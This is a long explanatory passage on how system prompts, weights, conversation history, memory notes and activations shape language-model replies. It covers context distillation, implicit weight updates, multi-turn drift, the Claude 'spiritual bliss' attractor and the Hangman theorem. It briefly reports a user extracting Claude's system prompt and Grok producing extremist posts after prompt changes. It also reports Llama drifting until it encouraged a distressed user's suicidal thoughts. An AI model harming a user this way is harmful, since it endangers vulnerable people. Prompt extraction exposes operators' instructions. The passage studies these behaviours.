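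Asking a model about its system prompt is a poor substitute for reading the prompt. eWeek reports that when a reporter asked Grok whether its makers had programmed it to discuss white genocide, Grok denied it. If xAI had already restored the old prompt, the denial may have been true of the context Grok had at that moment, but it was not evidence about the context that produced the earlier replies.

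Sometimes users supply the missing text themselves. Branwen's *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* describes a user who complained that Claude models couldn't do even the simplest copyediting on his blog posts. He had copied an old ChatGPT system prompt into Claude, and it made Claude say almost nothing. Had the prompt not been discovered, it would have been natural to attribute the failure to the models' weights.

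However, recovering the context doesn't always reveal the cause. After Grok produced extremist posts in July 2025, xAI ran what it called ablations (removing parts of a system to see what changes) and traced the behaviour to three lines in the instructions, which Willison quotes. One was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging, and another was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. Few people reading the lines beforehand would have predicted this, so the judge also needs a counterfactual test.

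### Where the speaker ends

xAI's apology for the July posts blamed a faulty update to the code that fed Grok its instructions. The cause, it said, was "independent of the underlying language model", as Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* reports. The company was treating the weights as one thing and the system prompt as another. Users, though, had been talking to Grok, and Grok was the two together.

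To say whether a situation caused what a speaker said, we have to decide what belongs to the speaker and what belongs to the situation. The formula for an output doesn't decide this. We can split the context in two and write

*y* = *f*(system prompt, rest of the context, weights, noise)

If the system prompt and the weights both stay the same, we can combine them into a new function *g* and write

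*y* = *g*(rest of the context, noise)

Both formulas describe the same computation, but in the first the system prompt is an input to the machine, and in the second it is part of the machine. The table shows how this choice affects the verdict on particular replies, assuming that the magazine's instruction, and not its assistant's training, produces the cheerful tone.

| What counts as the speaker | The magazine assistant's cheerful tone | Grok's answer to the baseball question |
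|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | The situation caused it, because the magazine asked for it. | The situation supplied the political content, in the altered prompt. |
| The weights and the system prompt | The speaker is cheerful by character. | The situation only triggered the reply, and the speaker supplied the political content. |

One reason to treat the system prompt as separate from the speaker is that someone else wrote it and can replace it in seconds. Thousands of companies may use the same weights with different system prompts, and it would be strange to count a new speaker every time one of them edits a sentence. But the system prompt stays in place from one user to the next, and it often sets manners, opinions and a name, which we would call character in a person.

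Treating the system prompt as part of the speaker also implies that the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May brought Grok closer to stimulus-freedom, because it made Grok's replies depend less on what users had said. But nobody would say that the change made Grok freer.

The same difficulty arises with people, in a milder form. Suppose a restaurant manager tells a waiter to recommend the fish, and the waiter recommends it to every table that evening. The instruction came from outside, but by the time a customer asks what's good, it is in the waiter's memory, and we treat the waiter as the speaker. Carchidi could answer that the waiter is free to recommend the lamb. If so, we treat the waiter as the speaker because the waiter can refuse, and the location of the instruction doesn't matter.

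After its release in July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes responded to the question "What do you think?" by searching for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI added a line to the system prompt, which Willison also quotes, telling the model that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis". Whether a model that then ignores Musk's views is following its own principle or an outside instruction depends on whether the speaker includes the system prompt or is the weights alone.

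A model may also mistake a system prompt's description of the user for a description of itself. In *Position is Power*, some replies began with words like "As someone living with a chronic condition", although the system prompt had said that the user had the condition. Neumann and colleagues saw this mostly in two of the smaller models.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Engineers can use context distillation to remove a system prompt and keep most of its effect. They train a model to respond without the prompt as it would have responded with it, using two copies of the model. The first copy receives the system prompt and a user's message, and the second receives only the message. At each token, a program compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token and adjusts the second copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the first's. The program repeats this with many different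 messages.

A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. We compute *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) for each possible token, where *p* is its probability in the first copy and *q* is its probability in the second, and add up the results. Suppose a sentence can end only in an exclamation mark or a full stop. The model gives these probabilities of 60% and 40% with the magazine's prompt, and 20% and 80% without it. The gap is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. If training moves the second copy to 50% and 50%, the gap falls to about 0.02, and it reaches zero when the copies agree.

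The user may see no difference, but if the speaker is the weights alone, the source of the cheerful tone has moved from the situation to the speaker. A deletion test can no longer trace the tone to an instruction, because the context doesn't contain one. An investigator would have to compare the weights from before and after the training.

Companies also train a character into the weights. In late 2025 Richard Weiss was extracting Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt when the model produced a section called "soul_overview", part of a document about Claude's values that ran to about 14,000 tokens. Models often invent parts of their system prompts, so Weiss regenerated the reply ten times, and the text stayed the same except for one missing parenthesis. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had trained Claude on a real document of this kind, so the model had recited text from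 its weights as if it were in the context.

Anthropic published the full document in January 2026 as Claude's constitution. Willison puts it at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. But that system prompt also dealt with character, and one passage said Claude needn't apologise to someone who is unnecessarily rude and can insist on kindness. If Claude stands up to a rude user in the chat app, you can't tell from the reply alone whether this came from the system prompt or the training.

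Engineers can put the same trait in either the prompt or the weights, so a verdict that depends on where the trait is has little to do with freedom. Carchidi could reply that people put it there in either case, but this reply, like the appeal to training data, is a claim about the model's whole history.

### A prompt as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues showed mathematically in *Learning without training* (July 2025) that reading a piece of context has the same effect on a layer's output as leaving that piece out and changing some of the layer's weights. This seems to make the boundary even less clear.

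A typical language model consists of a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. The attention part gathers information from the context and produces a list of numbers, or vector, for the token that the model is processing. The second part multiplies this vector by a table of weights, *W*, and does some further arithmetic. Let *a* be the vector that attention produces without the system prompt, and *a*′ the vector it produces with the prompt. The system prompt then changes attention's output by δ = *a*′ − *a*.

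We want a change to the weights, Δ*W*, that makes the vector without the system prompt give the same result as the vector with it, so that (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa*′. The smallest change that does this is

Δ*W* = (*W*δ)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Here *a*ᵀ is the vector *a* written as a row, and ‖*a*‖², which must not be zero, is the sum of the squares of its numbers. Multiplying the column *W*δ by the row *a*ᵀ gives a table in which every row is a multiple of *a*. Mathematicians call such a table rank-one because one row and a list of multipliers describe all of it.

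For example, suppose a layer has only two numbers in each vector, *W* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the system prompt changes *a* from (1, 1) to *a*′ = (1, 3). Then δ is (0, 2) and *W*δ is (2, 4). The squares of the entries of *a* sum to 2, so Δ*W* has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the second row is twice the first. The new weights, *W* + Δ*W*, have the rows (2, 2) and (2, 4), and multiplying them by (1, 1) gives (4, 6). Multiplying the old weights by (1, 3) also gives (4, 6), so the layer's output is the same whether we keep the system prompt or change the weights.

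Dherin and colleagues call this change to the weights implicit because the computer never makes it. The change belongs to a different calculation with the same result. In realistic models, the equivalence also requires adding a vector to each block's output, much like the vectors researchers add to a model's activations to steer it. They checked the full version on a ten-layer model trained on simple prediction problems, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. Because the result is exact algebra, the experiment mainly confirmed that rounding errors stayed small. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the single-block result to every position in the text, to later blocks and to more realistic layers.

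The weight change depends on *a*, which differs for each query and each new token, so we shouldn't conclude that a system prompt temporarily becomes part of the weights, and so part of the speaker. Suppose another message gives the vector (1, −1), and the system prompt again adds (0, 2), which makes it (1, 1). With the system prompt, the layer gives (2, 2). Without it, the weights we changed for the first message give (0, −2), as the original weights would, so the earlier change has no effect here. The second message needs its own Δ*W*, with the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2).

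Adding a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (4, 0) to *W* gives the right result for both messages. But the system prompt would then have no effect on a third message with the vector (0, 1), even if it should again have added (0, 2). When each vector has two numbers, one change to *W* can generally match two independent queries exactly, but it will usually fail on a third.

A fixed change to the weights can still approximate the text's effect well. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact changes for up to 100 queries and found the single change that fitted them best, which they call a thought patch. The more queries they used, the better it worked on new ones, though they tested this only on a one-block model with simple prediction problems. Context distillation similarly replaces the text with a lasting change to the weights that approximates its effect.

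They also describe the implicit changes as a kind of learning. As the model reads each token, the changes follow the form of gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights in training. But they acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can take that form. Their better evidence comes from a small model, in which the implicit changes reduced errors in much the same way as real training on the same examples did.

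The theorem applies to any part of the context, which is a problem for using it to argue that the system prompt is part of the speaker. It also applies to nearly all of the user's question, excluding only the token that the model is processing, and nobody thinks the question is part of the speaker who answers it. The implicit change also lasts only as long as the text it stands for. If the magazine deletes its system prompt, that change will disappear, but a tone that engineers have trained into the weights will remain.

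## Conversations in which the model reads its own words

A system prompt is in place before the user types anything, and the rest of the context grows during the conversation. When the user sends a second message, the chat software sends the whole exchange again, including the model's first reply, and the model continues from there. By the fifth turn, the context holds four earlier replies. Because replies tend to be longer than questions, the model may have written most of the conversation.

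*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) points out that products such as Claude Code summarise the early turns when a conversation gets too long. The model may then see only a summary of the user's first request.

### How a chance word reaches turn five

Suppose a user asks the sailing magazine's assistant for a boat name, and it answers "Call her Kittiwake." In the earlier example, "Kittiwake" had a 10% chance, so a different random number might have produced "Gannet". In turn two the user asks what colour to paint the hull, and the assistant suggests pale grey, like a kittiwake's back. In turn three it suggests black trim to match the bird's wingtips. In turn four the user mentions a Saturday launch, and the assistant wishes the little gull fair winds. In turn five the user types "Write one line for the invitation", and the assistant writes "Come and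 see our small grey gull take to the water."

The user has never mentioned a gull or the colour grey. We can use the counterfactual test to find where they came from. Suppose the invitation mentions a gull in 80 runs out of 100 (the counts here are invented). If we reword the fifth message as "One line for the invitation, please", the gull might appear in 79. If we keep only the fifth message, it would probably appear in none, since the context would no longer include what the invitation was for. If we instead change "Kittiwake" to "Gannet" in the first reply and let the model rewrite the later ones, the gull should almost never appear.

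The latest message explains why the assistant wrote an invitation, but very little of what the invitation said. The whole context explains much more, and its most important part was a word the model produced by chance four turns earlier.

Huang and colleagues used a language model to sort the messages in real chats and found that 36.4% of users' follow-up messages could be answered without the earlier conversation. For example, someone who asks about boat names and then about the capital of France gets "Paris" whether or not the model sees the earlier messages.

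### Whether a model's own words come from outside

If the model wrote "Kittiwake", it is not obvious that the word can later count as an external stimulus.

A model's earlier replies can arguably count as input, because they reach the model in the same way as everything else in the context. Only the markers identify them as the assistant's, and a developer can put any text between those markers. Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with random passages from Wikipedia or random code. In one case the model apologised, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although it had written none of them. A person would usually remember not having said such things, but the model had only the transcript as evidence.

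Models can sometimes recognise machine-written text by its style. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test in which models had to distinguish real users' messages from a model's imitations of them. More capable models did better. But this judgement is about how a text reads, so an outsider could also make it, and it requires no memory of writing the text.

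The other answer is that the stimulus isn't external, because the model made it. We can see what this adds by writing out the first two turns, where *s* is the system prompt and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the user's messages:

*y*₁ = *f*(*s*, *u*₁, weights, noise₁)

*y*₂ = *f*(*s*, *u*₁, *y*₁, *u*₂, weights, noise₂)

The first reply, *y*₁, is part of the input to the second. But we already know what *y*₁ depends on, so we can substitute the first line into the second and get a new function *F*:

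*y*₂ = *F*(*s*, *u*₁, *u*₂, weights, noise₁, noise₂)

The model's own words have vanished from the list of causes. If we repeat the substitution up to turn five, we are left with the system prompt, the user's five messages, the weights and five lots of noise. So the earlier replies don't introduce a new cause. They carry forward what the weights and chance contributed in earlier turns, and that contribution can build up. (In a real conversation the user also reacts to the replies, so *u*₂ depends partly on *y*₁.)

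The two answers are compatible. Someone who apologises for a tactless remark at dinner is responding to a situation they created. Similarly, "Kittiwake" came from the model and then became part of its input. The user therefore has less control over the content of later replies, which gives some support to the view that Carchidi overstates how tightly prompts constrain a model. But the replies still depend on the context, since anyone who can edit the transcript can change them.

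### How the hold of a system prompt weakens

As the conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the context. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the prompt's influence shrinks too. They wrote 100 system prompts whose effects a short program could check, such as "Always reply in French." They gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts and had them talk for eight rounds. To measure a prompt's effect at a given round, they replaced the partner's message in that round with a standard question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and checked whether the answer followed the prompt, for example by being in French.

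Across 200 such pairings, the copies gradually stopped following their own system prompts and began to follow their partner's. For example, a copy paired with a relentlessly happy one might grow more cheerful, although it had seen only its partner's remarks and never the instruction behind them.

The researchers suspected that attention was giving the system prompt less weight. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This showed only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it declined together, so the researchers also increased the share by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns a share of 25% into 50%. The model then followed its system prompt better, although strong settings lowered its score on a general knowledge test. This suggests that attention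 was part of the cause, at least in a model that is now very old.

### Getting lost in a conversation

A year later, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared how well models do a task when they get it all at once and when they get it in pieces. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and school mathematics, and split each into short messages. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. The split version mentions the melting last. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models, with ten runs of each condition, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

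Scores fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the full instruction in one message. Models that received all the pieces together as a list kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the splitting itself accounted for little of the drop.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers compared each model's best runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its worst (the 10th percentile). In conversation, the best runs scored 16% lower and the gap between best and worst grew by 112%. Turning off sampling hardly narrowed the gap in conversation. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once, a temperature of 0 cut the gap from about 18 points to 3, but in conversation the gap stayed at around 30 points even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. We would expect this if small early differences, such as those from rounding, grow as each reply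 feeds into the next.

Laban and colleagues think that models answer too early and then rely on those answers. If the user mentions the 60 snowballs before mentioning the melting, the model may answer three hours. When the user adds that 8 melt every hour, the model should start again and get five, but "three hours" is now in its context. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the cause is a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret it, not a lack of ability.

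Neither account shows how much harm the model's own words do. Measuring that requires changing those words while keeping the user's messages the same. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, all of which still did worse in conversation. The researchers took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

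Removing the model's earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations on pass-or-fail tasks into successes, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Across all the tasks, the average gain was only about 2.7 points out of 100, because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. Scores rose by 22 points when the task was to call the right software functions, but fell by 13 in programming, where a model presumably benefits from seeing its earlier code. The shorter context did not cause the gains, since repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply had almost exactly the same effect in a subset of 264 conversations.

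They also replaced one reply at a time. In 76 of 157 failed conversations, at least one replacement led to success. This probably overstates how often a single reply caused the failure. The researchers had selected conversations that went badly on tasks the model could do, so some would have gone better on a second attempt even without a changed reply, and each typically got several attempts. When they repeated 60 of the most influential changes, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. The comparison of whole histories is better evidence, and it shows that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones.

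The effect also appears outside simulations. Huang and colleagues found errors or habits carried over from earlier replies in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's turns in real chats. When a user asked another model for code using one statistical method and then a different one, the model kept a setting that belonged to the first. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with filler of the same length, all 96 of the carried-over errors they retested disappeared. This is to be expected because the filler contained nothing to carry over, but it rules out length alone as the cause.

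### Drifting out of character

A long conversation can also change the character a model plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for each role, then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a reply's position along it measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

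Requests for code or practical instructions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted steadily until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Holding its activations within the normal range made the response less harmful, which is evidence that the drift contributed to the harm.

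So drift depends on a conversation's topic as well as its length, and in these conversations the user supplied the topic. Pushing the activations far from the assistant end often produced a mystical, theatrical style, which also appeared when researchers had two copies of Claude talk to each other without a human.

### Two copies with no task

In this kind of experiment, software passes each copy's reply to the other as though a user had sent it. No person writes anything after the opening instruction.

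Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of the model, with openings such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most were discussing cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. Anthropic said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

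Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models for the Mythos Preview system card, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Each conversation opened with a variation on "You may act freely in this open-ended context." Bliss no longer appeared from the 4.5 generation onward, but the conversations still tended to get stuck.

| Model | How many of its conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
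| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop | 55% |

Other companies' models behave in similar ways. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of six models, only one of which was a Claude model, exchange 60 messages, and several reached the bliss state. The researchers then placed the finished dialogues before survey questions and safety tests. The dialogues consistently shifted the models' stated beliefs and made safe responses more common, so text the models had written affected what they wrote next, even on unrelated subjects.

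### Training, the opening or feedback

The bliss state may reflect a tendency from training. The Claude comparison supports this, since very similar openings led to different endings in different models. Automated tests also support it. They gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and it still reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of them. In one test, it began by planning a criminal network on the dark web and ended by writing about the emptiness of all things.

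Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found a similar pattern in debates. Copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns, and the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers that represented its content and style. Replies from different models started close together and moved apart over the turns, towards a region typical of each model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles and when the researchers repeated selected debates with new random seeds.

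Their main score for how separate these regions are is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance already includes the spread within each model's replies, so the score always exceeds 1. Two models whose debates ended in the same region would score 2, and half of the eight models listed score less than that. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence.

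Another possible explanation, though a partial one, is the opening prompt. Telling a model that it has complete freedom and connecting it to another AI makes a conversation about what it is like to be an AI very likely. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that a single model will describe subjective experience if a prompt keeps it attending to its own processing, so that part of the pattern doesn't require a second copy of the model. But the opening prompt can't explain why later models given much the same words behaved differently, or why the state appeared in tests with quite different instructions.

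When Anthropic let the copies of Opus 4 end the conversation, the copies usually did so at about seven turns, after they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but before they reached the spiritual stage. The bliss therefore depended partly on software that kept prompting them for another message after the conversation had reached a natural end.

The third reading is feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations to a game in which an image generator repeatedly copies its own picture until it becomes a grotesque caricature. If each copy of Claude replies slightly more warmly than its partner did, a small bias can become extreme. A trait that grows 10% stronger every turn would roughly double after seven turns and be about 17 times as strong after 30. If it instead weakened by 10% every turn, only about 4% would be left after 30.

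Feedback needs a bias to amplify, so it is compatible with the first explanation. Training could supply the bias, the opening could bring it out, and the loop could amplify it. The evidence for the loop is less direct, because a conversation can move from greetings to philosophy to farewells without amplifying anything. Changing the partner is a better test. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku drew others towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This shows that a partner's words affect where a conversation goes, but not that each turn strengthens what came before. Of the three explanations, a tendency in the weights has the best support.

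As with the near-empty prompts, the few words a person supplied don't determine what the models wrote. Carchidi could point out, though, that the results are poor examples of free speech. Anthropic noticed that the models lacked direction when they had no outside objective. Some pairs invented a small project, and two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together, but such structure usually faded within a few turns. If a model's words are appropriate because of people's aims, as Carchidi holds, we would expect roughly this lack of direction once those aims are gone.

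### Notes from earlier conversations

A new conversation normally starts with none of this history, but many products have memory features that let an assistant use what a user said in earlier conversations.

They usually work by saving text. During or after a conversation, the model or another program writes a note, such as "The user's boat is called Kittiwake and has a grey hull", and the software stores it outside the model. In a later conversation, the software may put all the notes into the context at the start, or search for those that seem relevant. The model may also have a tool for opening the stored files. In the Claude Code session described earlier, the text that loaded before the user typed anything included notes from previous sessions.

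The notes can only enter the formula as context, because the noise is new each time and the weights stay the same. A note therefore affects a reply in the same way as a system prompt or an earlier message, and a deletion test can measure its influence.

Memory lets a randomly chosen word affect outputs for much longer. If the user asks the magazine's assistant for a Christmas card in December, it may draw on the note and suggest a gull in a Santa hat. The gull comes from a sentence in the context, which a program wrote months earlier because the model had randomly picked "Kittiwake" over "Gannet". It will seem unprompted to a user who has forgotten the earlier chat.

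## Whether a model can hold a state that its context does not contain

Notes from an earlier chat affect a reply only by becoming text in the new context. But people can also act on things they have never put into words. If a friend thinks of a number and says "I've got one", the friend's later answers depend on that number, even though you don't know what it is. A chat model that could keep a number in mind this way would have an internal state, meaning anything inside the system other than the text of the context that could affect what it writes.

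In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary chat models can't hold a state that their context does not contain. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in the ones that are in the word.

### The Hangman theorem

Baldelli and colleagues define a public-only chat agent as one whose replies depend only on the conversation the user can see, and possibly on chance. They set two requirements for a host. Hidden-state consistency means that every answer is the one the rules dictate for a single fixed secret word. Public underdetermination means that the conversation leaves at least two words possible until the player's guesses narrow them to one. They prove that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

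Suppose the guesses have produced the pattern "_ a _ e", which fits both "game" and "lake", and the player asks about the letter "g". The correct answer is yes if the host chose "game" and no if the host chose "lake". A public-only agent has only the conversation to go on, which is the same in both cases, so its probability of answering yes is also the same. If it says yes 70% of the time, it will be right in 70% of the games where the word was "game" and in 30% of those where it was "lake". These two figures add up to 100% whatever the probability of a yes, so the agent can't always be right for both words. It could avoid the problem by writing the word into the conversation, but then the word would no longer be secret.

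The formula for a second reply leads to the same result. The random number that the software used in the first turn can affect the second reply only through the first reply's words. If that number led to "game" rather than "lake", but the first reply showed only four blanks, the choice cannot affect the second reply.

The proof also needs to assume that the host might have chosen either word, which neither requirement states. A program that always used "lake" would meet both requirements. Its answers would always fit one word, and a player who didn't know the program couldn't rule out "game" until a guess separated the two. A better program could turn the player's opening message into a number and use it to pick a word from a list, so that different openings usually led to different words. It wouldn't need a memory, because it could repeat the calculation every turn. A language model might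 similarly work out the same word each turn from its weights and the opening text. The theorem therefore shows only that a public-only agent can't keep a random choice that isn't recorded in the text, which is less than the paper's title suggests.

### Forking the conversation

A single game can't show whether the host had a word in mind, because a host who improvises can answer each guess so that at least one word still fits.

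Baldelli and colleagues therefore stopped each game after four turns (the player's opening message and three guesses) and made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. They tested five words that fitted the game so far, including the revealed one. The model passed if it had not already revealed the word during the game, and if it answered yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. Choosing each of the five answers by coin toss would lead to a pass about 3% of the time.

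The table gives the percentage of games that each model passed, out of 50 for each combination of model and design.

| What the model could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| The conversation and its own earlier private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| The conversation and private notes that it could update if it chose | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
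| The conversation and private notes that it had to review every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Some models that saw only the public conversation said yes to several words, and others said no to all of them, including the word they had just revealed. Four existing memory systems did no better at Hangman, passing between 0% and 14% of games. They had saved facts from the conversation, such as that the user wanted to guess the letter "h", but the secret word had never appeared there.

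Three commercial chat products were also tested on 25 November 2025, and all three played the game without having a word. Gemini's app displayed a summary of the model's private reasoning. In the first turn, the model picked "GALAXY" and printed six blanks. When the user asked whether there was an A, it settled on "JUNGLE" and answered no.

Whether a product has this problem depends on whether its software keeps the private reasoning between turns. OpenAI usually advises dropping it for gpt-oss, but a company could keep it without retraining the model.

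### Private notes and favourite words

The Hangman experiments remedied this by adding text to the context. In the design with compulsory notes, the model rewrote a short file after each turn, and the software put the file back into the context for the next turn without showing it to the user. In one file, the model recorded that the secret word was "puzzle" and that the player had three lives left. These notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning.

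The successful hosts kept the word secret from the user, but it was in their context. If someone edited the notes to change "puzzle" to "planet", the model would presumably continue with the new word. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a model can hold a state that its context does not contain. It suggests that, for these models, writing the word down was much more reliable than trying to keep it without notes.

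Some results suggest, though, that a model can arrive at the same secret again without a record. In a second game, the model had to choose an illness and answer questions about its symptoms. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of these games with only the public conversation and 50% with one of the memory systems that stored nothing secret, which is far more than coin tosses would achieve. When the researchers counted the secrets that models revealed, this model strongly favoured sarcoidosis, an uncommon inflammatory disease. In Hangman it most often chose "planet", while GPT-OSS 20B most often chose "python". A model that tends to choose sarcoidosis whenever it reads the rules of the game may well choose it again four turns later, which would explain the higher scores, although the researchers didn't test this.

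Notes didn't always help either. Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of the illness games with any of the designs, often because it had named the illness in its replies.

### Activations and the cache

While it produces a reply, a model has states that aren't text. To choose the next token, it computes activations, which consist of a long list of numbers for each token in the context at each layer. When the model processes a new token, attention uses some of the numbers computed for earlier tokens. The software stores these in a cache because recomputing them for every new token would be slow.

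The cache stores activations that can be recomputed from the text, because the activations for a token depend only on the weights, that token and the tokens before it. If an engineer deletes the cache, the software can rebuild it, and the reply will continue as it would have done, apart from small rounding effects. So although the user never sees the cache and it lasts at least as long as the reply, it only saves time and isn't an additional cause of the output.

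This also explains why the Hangman theorem still applies to a model with internal activations. Suppose a model's activations represent the word "lake" as it prints four blanks. The same conversation and weights would produce the same activations, so the model can't hold "lake" in one round and "game" in another if the two transcripts are identical. It could hold "lake" in both, however, and if its later answers drew on that state, it would be a consistent host. The low scores show that the tested models rarely managed this, but not that it is impossible.

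A cache could hold information that is missing from the text if the software handled it carelessly. Suppose the model's private reasoning mentions "lake", and the software then deletes the reasoning but keeps the stored numbers for the blanks that came after it. The model computed those numbers while "lake" was in its context, so they may still contain information about the word in the next turn. Software normally prevents this by recomputing everything after the first change in the text. A system without that safeguard would have an internal state that its current context does not contain, but earlier text would still have caused it.

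### Recovering the text from the activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the activations fixed by a context and the model's weights almost always reveal that context. With probability one, the function from prompts to last-token activations is injective, meaning that two different prompts never give the same activations.

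A toy model with a single weight *w* shows how the proof works. Suppose prompt A produces the activation *w* and prompt B produces *w*². The two activations are equal only if *w* is 0 or 1. If we pick *w* at random from a continuous range, the chance of picking either value is zero.

A real model's activations are complicated functions of billions of weights, but they are real-analytic, which is a strict form of smoothness. The difference between two prompts' activations is therefore either zero for every setting of the weights, or zero only on a set so thin that a random setting will miss it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by showing how to construct a setting at which the two prompts give different activations. They also prove that ordinary training doesn't push the weights onto the thin set. Someone could still deliberately make two prompts produce the same activations,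 for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Computers round numbers, so the researchers also looked for collisions directly. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none. They then took ten prompts with very similar activations and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

They could also recover the prompt. Their program needs the activations for every position at one layer. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the activations at the first position, then does the same for each later position. With the small model GPT-2, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without a mistake, in an average of 28 seconds. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that models are invertible only for inputs that are real text. If researchers construct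 arbitrary numerical inputs that produce nearly the same output, those inputs needn't resemble the original.

This theorem shows that different prompts produce different activations, but not that the prompt controls the reply. The differences may be far too small to change a single word. Even if someone could recover the whole prompt from the activations, that wouldn't show that any of it determined what the model said. The theorem also isn't needed to show that the context and weights fix the activations, since that follows from how the program works.

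### A rhyme chosen in advance

Activations can represent words that the model has not yet written. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in March 2025, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the same couplet to distinguish improvising from planning. An improvising model would write the second line one token at a time and select a rhyme only at the end, while a planning model would select "rabbit" first and then choose the other words to lead up to it.

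Anthropic's researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although they had expected it to improvise. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself, it ended in "jaguar". When they added the feature for a planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, adding "green" led the model to write a second line about a verdant meadow.

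Planning of this kind varies widely between models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. To test whether the model used this information, they replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then followed the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, because those models went on using the last word of the first line instead.

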